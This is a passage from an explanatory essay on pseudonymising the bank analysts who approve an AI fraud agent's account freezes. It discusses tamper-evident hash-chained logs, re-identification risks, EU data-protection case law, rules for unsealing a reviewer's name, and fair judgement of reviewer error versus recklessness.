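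Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash and hide the edit. To prevent this, the bank can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor can't read the entries from the hash, but can later check that nobody has rewritten them. The chain can't show whether the original entry was true.

Chaining also gives the bank a practical reason to store names elsewhere, because deleting Pritchard's name from a chained entry would break the chain. If the entry contains only her code, R-0417, the bank can delete her row from the table years later and leave the log intact.

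### How people could still identify her

The simplest way to identify a coded analyst is to look at the rota. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of EU regulators, explains the principle in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Many people on a street may be wearing black suits and many may be walking dogs, but perhaps only one is doing both. Likewise, the bank has many fraud analysts and many people who work at night, but it may have only one fraud analyst on shift at 3 a.m.

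The role and time in the entry can still identify the reviewer, however strongly the name is encrypted. Limniotis (2026) similarly notes in *Cryptographic Foundations of Pseudonymisation for Personal Data Protection* that a birth date, gender and postcode can identify a patient whose name and social security number have been removed. The bank could show most readers only the week of a decision and how long it took, since the 96 seconds matter more to them than the 14:39 timestamp. Investigators could still see the exact time.

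Pritchard's writing could also reveal who she is. If she always types "pls check w/ branch", anyone who gets emails from her might recognise it. Because the code links her decisions, a colleague who recognises one entry can identify all the others as hers. A menu of standard reasons would hide her style, but she could no longer explain anything unusual. It would be better to show her own words only to investigators.

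The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. A colleague who would never spend a weekend comparing the log with old emails to identify a reviewer might ask an agent to do it.

Administrators are a bigger danger, because they may not have to guess. If the same person runs the log and the table of names and can also reach the keys, storing the log and table separately gives little protection. Zimmer and colleagues therefore recommend separating the components, so that someone who breaks into one doesn't automatically get the rest. The bank also has to check less obvious places, such as sign-in records and backups. Pritchard signs in under her own name, so those records could show who was using the review screen at 14:39. Backups may contain both the log and the table.

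Finally, a court can order the bank to reveal a name even if the bank has promised to keep it sealed. In the early 2000s, researchers working for Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep the recordings sealed until the interviewees died. In 2011 the US government demanded recordings on behalf of police investigating a 1972 murder, and courts ordered the college to hand some over. The project director's contract had limited the promise to what American law allowed, but the forms the interviewees signed didn't mention this limit.

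Splitting the key wouldn't have helped, because a court can order all the custodians to cooperate. The bank can protect old names only by deleting them on a fixed schedule, after the time for complaints has passed and before anyone asks for them. The bank should explicitly mention courts in its promise to Pritchard.

### When is a code personal data?

The bank might hope that data protection law no longer applies to its log once it has replaced names with codes. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar argument in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025).

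The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it took over the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments had no access to the names or the key linking them to the codes.

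The SRB then sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued Banco Popular. People filed five complaints that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data for Deloitte, which couldn't tell who had written them.

The court's decision has three parts that matter for an intervention log:

- **Opinions are about the people who hold them.** The comments related to their authors because they expressed personal views. The court relied on an earlier case in which an examiner's remarks on a script related to the examiner. "Fits fraud pattern" is therefore information about Pritchard as well as about the customer.
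- **The same coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another.** The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which could match codes to names. They might not be for Deloitte, if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in some other way, such as by cross-checking other information.
- **The duty to inform people depends on the organisation that collects the data.** The SRB knew who the commenters were when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data, whatever Deloitte could or couldn't work out.

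If the bank is in France, its coded log is clearly personal data when the bank itself holds it. Pritchard can ask for a copy of her entries, and the bank has to tell her who else will receive them. Coding reduces the risk to her, but it doesn't release the bank from its duties.

The coded log may be anonymous for the company that makes the freeze agent if the bank sends it without the rota and the company uses it for its own research. But if the company analyses the log on the bank's behalf, the EDPB would judge the data from the bank's position, so they would still be personal. A contract that forbids the company to identify analysts isn't enough to make the data anonymous, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one.

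R-0417 also reveals more than the SRB's codes did. The SRB gave each comment a new code, whereas Pritchard's code links 300 decisions a day, including their times and her wording. The more entries a recipient can link, the more chances it has to find one that identifies her.

The law may still change. The European Commission has proposed a new definition of personal data that would build on parts of the ruling, and the EDPB opposed it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data. Negotiations on the final text come next. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the European Trade Union Institute has studied the Commission's wider package and thinks it would weaken employees' data rights. Pritchard relies on those rights to see her own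 entries.

### Rules for opening a name

Cryptography can ensure that nobody learns a name unless two custodians agree, but the custodians still need rules for when to agree. Zimmer and colleagues leave the procedure for revealing an identity to future work, so the bank would have to write its own, preferably before a customer complains. The bank could accept five grounds for revealing a name.

| Ground | What the bank needs first | What may follow |
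|---|---|---|
| A decision seriously harmed someone | A question that only the reviewer can answer | An interview, then a judgement of her conduct |
| One code's decisions look careless | A second check of a random sample | Training, a lighter queue or discipline |
| Suspected misuse | Specific evidence, such as a link to the customer | Discipline or a report to the police |
| A court or regulator demands the name | A valid order | Whatever the order requires |
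| The reviewer asks | Her request | Her own use of the record |

The list of reasons to unseal a name doesn't include curiosity, appraisals or a newspaper's interest. It also leaves out ordinary mistakes, because the bank can correct those by sending a message to the reviewer's code.

These grounds are broader than the ones that allow Denmark's air traffic investigators to name a controller to management. One of the Danish grounds is gross negligence, which SKYbrary describes as a "direct repudiation of duties" and as extremely rare in aviation incidents. If the bank unsealed names every week, its grounds would probably be too broad.

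The custodians who decide whether to open a name should work outside the fraud department. They might be the head of internal audit, the data protection officer and somebody the analysts elect. Any two can open a name, so the two managers could outvote the analysts' representative. A veto would prevent that, but it would also let the representative shield a careless colleague out of friendship. A reasonable compromise is for the representative to see every request and put any objection on file.

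The custodians should first consider whether anyone else needs the name. Like an airline's flight-data gatekeeper, one of them could contact Pritchard and pass on her answer. If the customer asks whether her ex-husband's new partner handled her account, the custodians can compare the partner's code with the one in the entry and answer "no" without learning that the analyst was Pritchard. Limniotis notes that this kind of check works even with codes that nobody can reverse.

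**Notice and reply.** The custodians should tell Pritchard that they are unsealing her identity before her managers learn her name. They could delay notice if it might let someone destroy evidence, but only until a fixed date. She should then get the log entry, a copy of what her screen showed and the quota that applied that day, with paid time to answer before anyone reaches a conclusion. The bank should include her answer whenever it sends the conclusion to anyone.

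Each time a reviewer's name is unsealed, the custodians should record who asked for it, on what grounds, who agreed, who learned it and what happened next. They should also record refusals. This record needs its own hash chain, because a manager who opened a name improperly would have a reason to delete the evidence. Staff could see the totals every year.

A manager who learns Pritchard's name because of the funeral can't forget it when deciding on promotions. The bank can forbid that use, but it will have trouble proving that a manager broke the rule. It could at least limit how much the manager learns by giving each analyst a new code every quarter, much as Petersen's prototype changes codes according to time and use. An opening would then expose about 60 shifts, or 18,000 of Pritchard's decisions, instead of her whole career, though that would still be plenty for comparing override rates.

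### Which conduct deserves punishment?

Once the custodians have opened a name, somebody has to judge what the reviewer did. Organisations that adopt a just culture often use a scheme by David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, which distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

- **Human error** is a slip or lapse that the person didn't intend. The organisation should support the person and look for the cause.
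- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't notice or wrongly thinks is justified. The organisation should coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut.
- **Reckless behaviour** means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Here the organisation may punish.

The response depends on the analyst's conduct, not on how much harm it caused. An analyst whose reckless approvals happened to cause no harm all year deserves the same treatment as an equally reckless one whose approval ruined a funeral.

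Investigators can apply such distinctions with a substitution test popularised by the psychologist James Reason. They ask whether someone else with similar training and experience would probably have acted differently with the information available at the time. If not, there is little reason to blame the individual.

People answering that question usually know how the case ended, so hindsight can distort their answer. With an intervention log, the bank can do better by running the test. It could mix the funeral case into an ordinary queue of closed cases and give it to twelve other analysts, each with the same screen and 96 seconds. If nine of them approve the freeze, the entry is poor evidence against Pritchard.

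However, if everyone in the department approves freezes without reading them, every careless analyst passes the test. That result would be a reason to investigate the managers, but it wouldn't make the approvals acceptable.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker raises a more basic objection. He argues that someone has to draw the line between honest error and recklessness because the facts alone don't settle it, so it matters who has that power. At the bank, it might be the operations manager who set the quota of 300. If he calls Pritchard's approval reckless, nobody will ask about his quota.

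This is a strong reason to keep the operations manager out of the decision. It could go to a panel that includes analysts from another team and somebody from outside the department, and Pritchard should be able to appeal. Marx's distinctions are still useful, since the alternatives are to punish everyone or no one.

### Two reviewers

Pritchard had 96 seconds and no branch note. She gave a thin reason, and she could have questioned the matching surname. If she read what was on the screen and missed its significance, that was human error. If she had got used to skimming to keep up, it was at-risk behaviour, and coaching her would achieve little while the quota rewarded skimming. Nothing in the entry suggests that she knowingly ignored a danger. The bank should correct the screen, give analysts more time and tell her how the case turned out.

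Her colleague with the phone has 12 minutes for each case and can see every branch note, but he reviews for less than three minutes a day. If he knows that the agent makes mistakes and that a wrong freeze can leave someone without money, his conduct is reckless and the bank may discipline him, even if none of his approvals has hurt anyone yet. An analyst with the same training and time would probably have opened the notes.

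The log alone isn't enough to decide even his case. If a supervisor told him that another team had already checked his cases and that his signature was a formality, he would have a partial defence, and the supervisor would have to explain those assurances. The bank needs to hear his account before it decides, which is why the right to reply matters even for people who look obviously guilty. The bank should also ask why nobody noticed that his working day lasted three minutes.

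### Should the log include the reviewer's own account?

Pritchard might say that she felt rushed, or that she saw the surname and assumed the agent had already considered it. The bank could put this account in the log entry or keep it in a separate file that only investigators can open.

Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, offer some evidence for a separate file. They followed an unnamed safety-critical organisation with about 400 front-line operators for two years. At first, operators had to report their own mistakes to their line managers. Operators were surprisingly willing, because others would have reported them anyway and a quick confession ended the matter. But the confessions weren't necessarily honest. One operator admitted not telling the truth, and said the manager's wrong assumption had helped keep up a more favourable version of events.

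About six months into the study, the organisation let operators report in confidence to safety staff who were operators themselves. Operators then reported more often and in more detail, and investigators began to write about conflicting goals and working conditions instead of one person's inattention. An entry such as "Fits fraud pattern" is much like the old confessions, since it meets the formal requirement but contains almost no information.

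But the operators reported more mainly because they could now make a difference, not because they were safe from punishment. If the bank kept Pritchard's account confidential but never corrected her screen, she might not write another. Dekker and Laursen were also closely involved in the change and gave no figures for the increase. Their study can't separate the effect of confidentiality from the effect of being interviewed by a colleague who understood the work.

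There are also good arguments against a separate file. A customer's lawyer who gets only the log will see 96 seconds and three words, while the explanation that would lead to the product designer is in a file the lawyer can't open. A file meant to protect Pritchard could therefore leave her in the moral crumple zone. The bank could also use it to hide how long it had known about the missing notes. And the file may not stay closed, because the bank has nothing like the legal privilege that protects some American hospitals' analysis of errors.

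On balance, the bank should keep Pritchard's statements in a separate file but record the facts they lead to in the log. If she tells an investigator that she never saw the branch's note, the investigator can confirm this from the software and add it to entry 212 as a dated correction, without quoting her. The customer would then learn what went wrong, and Pritchard's remarks about feeling rushed would stay in the separate file.

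She should also be free to add her own explanation to the log, since it may be her best defence. This could put pressure on others to do the same, because if most analysts explain a bad freeze, one who doesn't will look as if she has something to hide. Investigators should therefore draw no conclusion from a missing explanation, and the bank should tell analysts this before they decide whether to write one.
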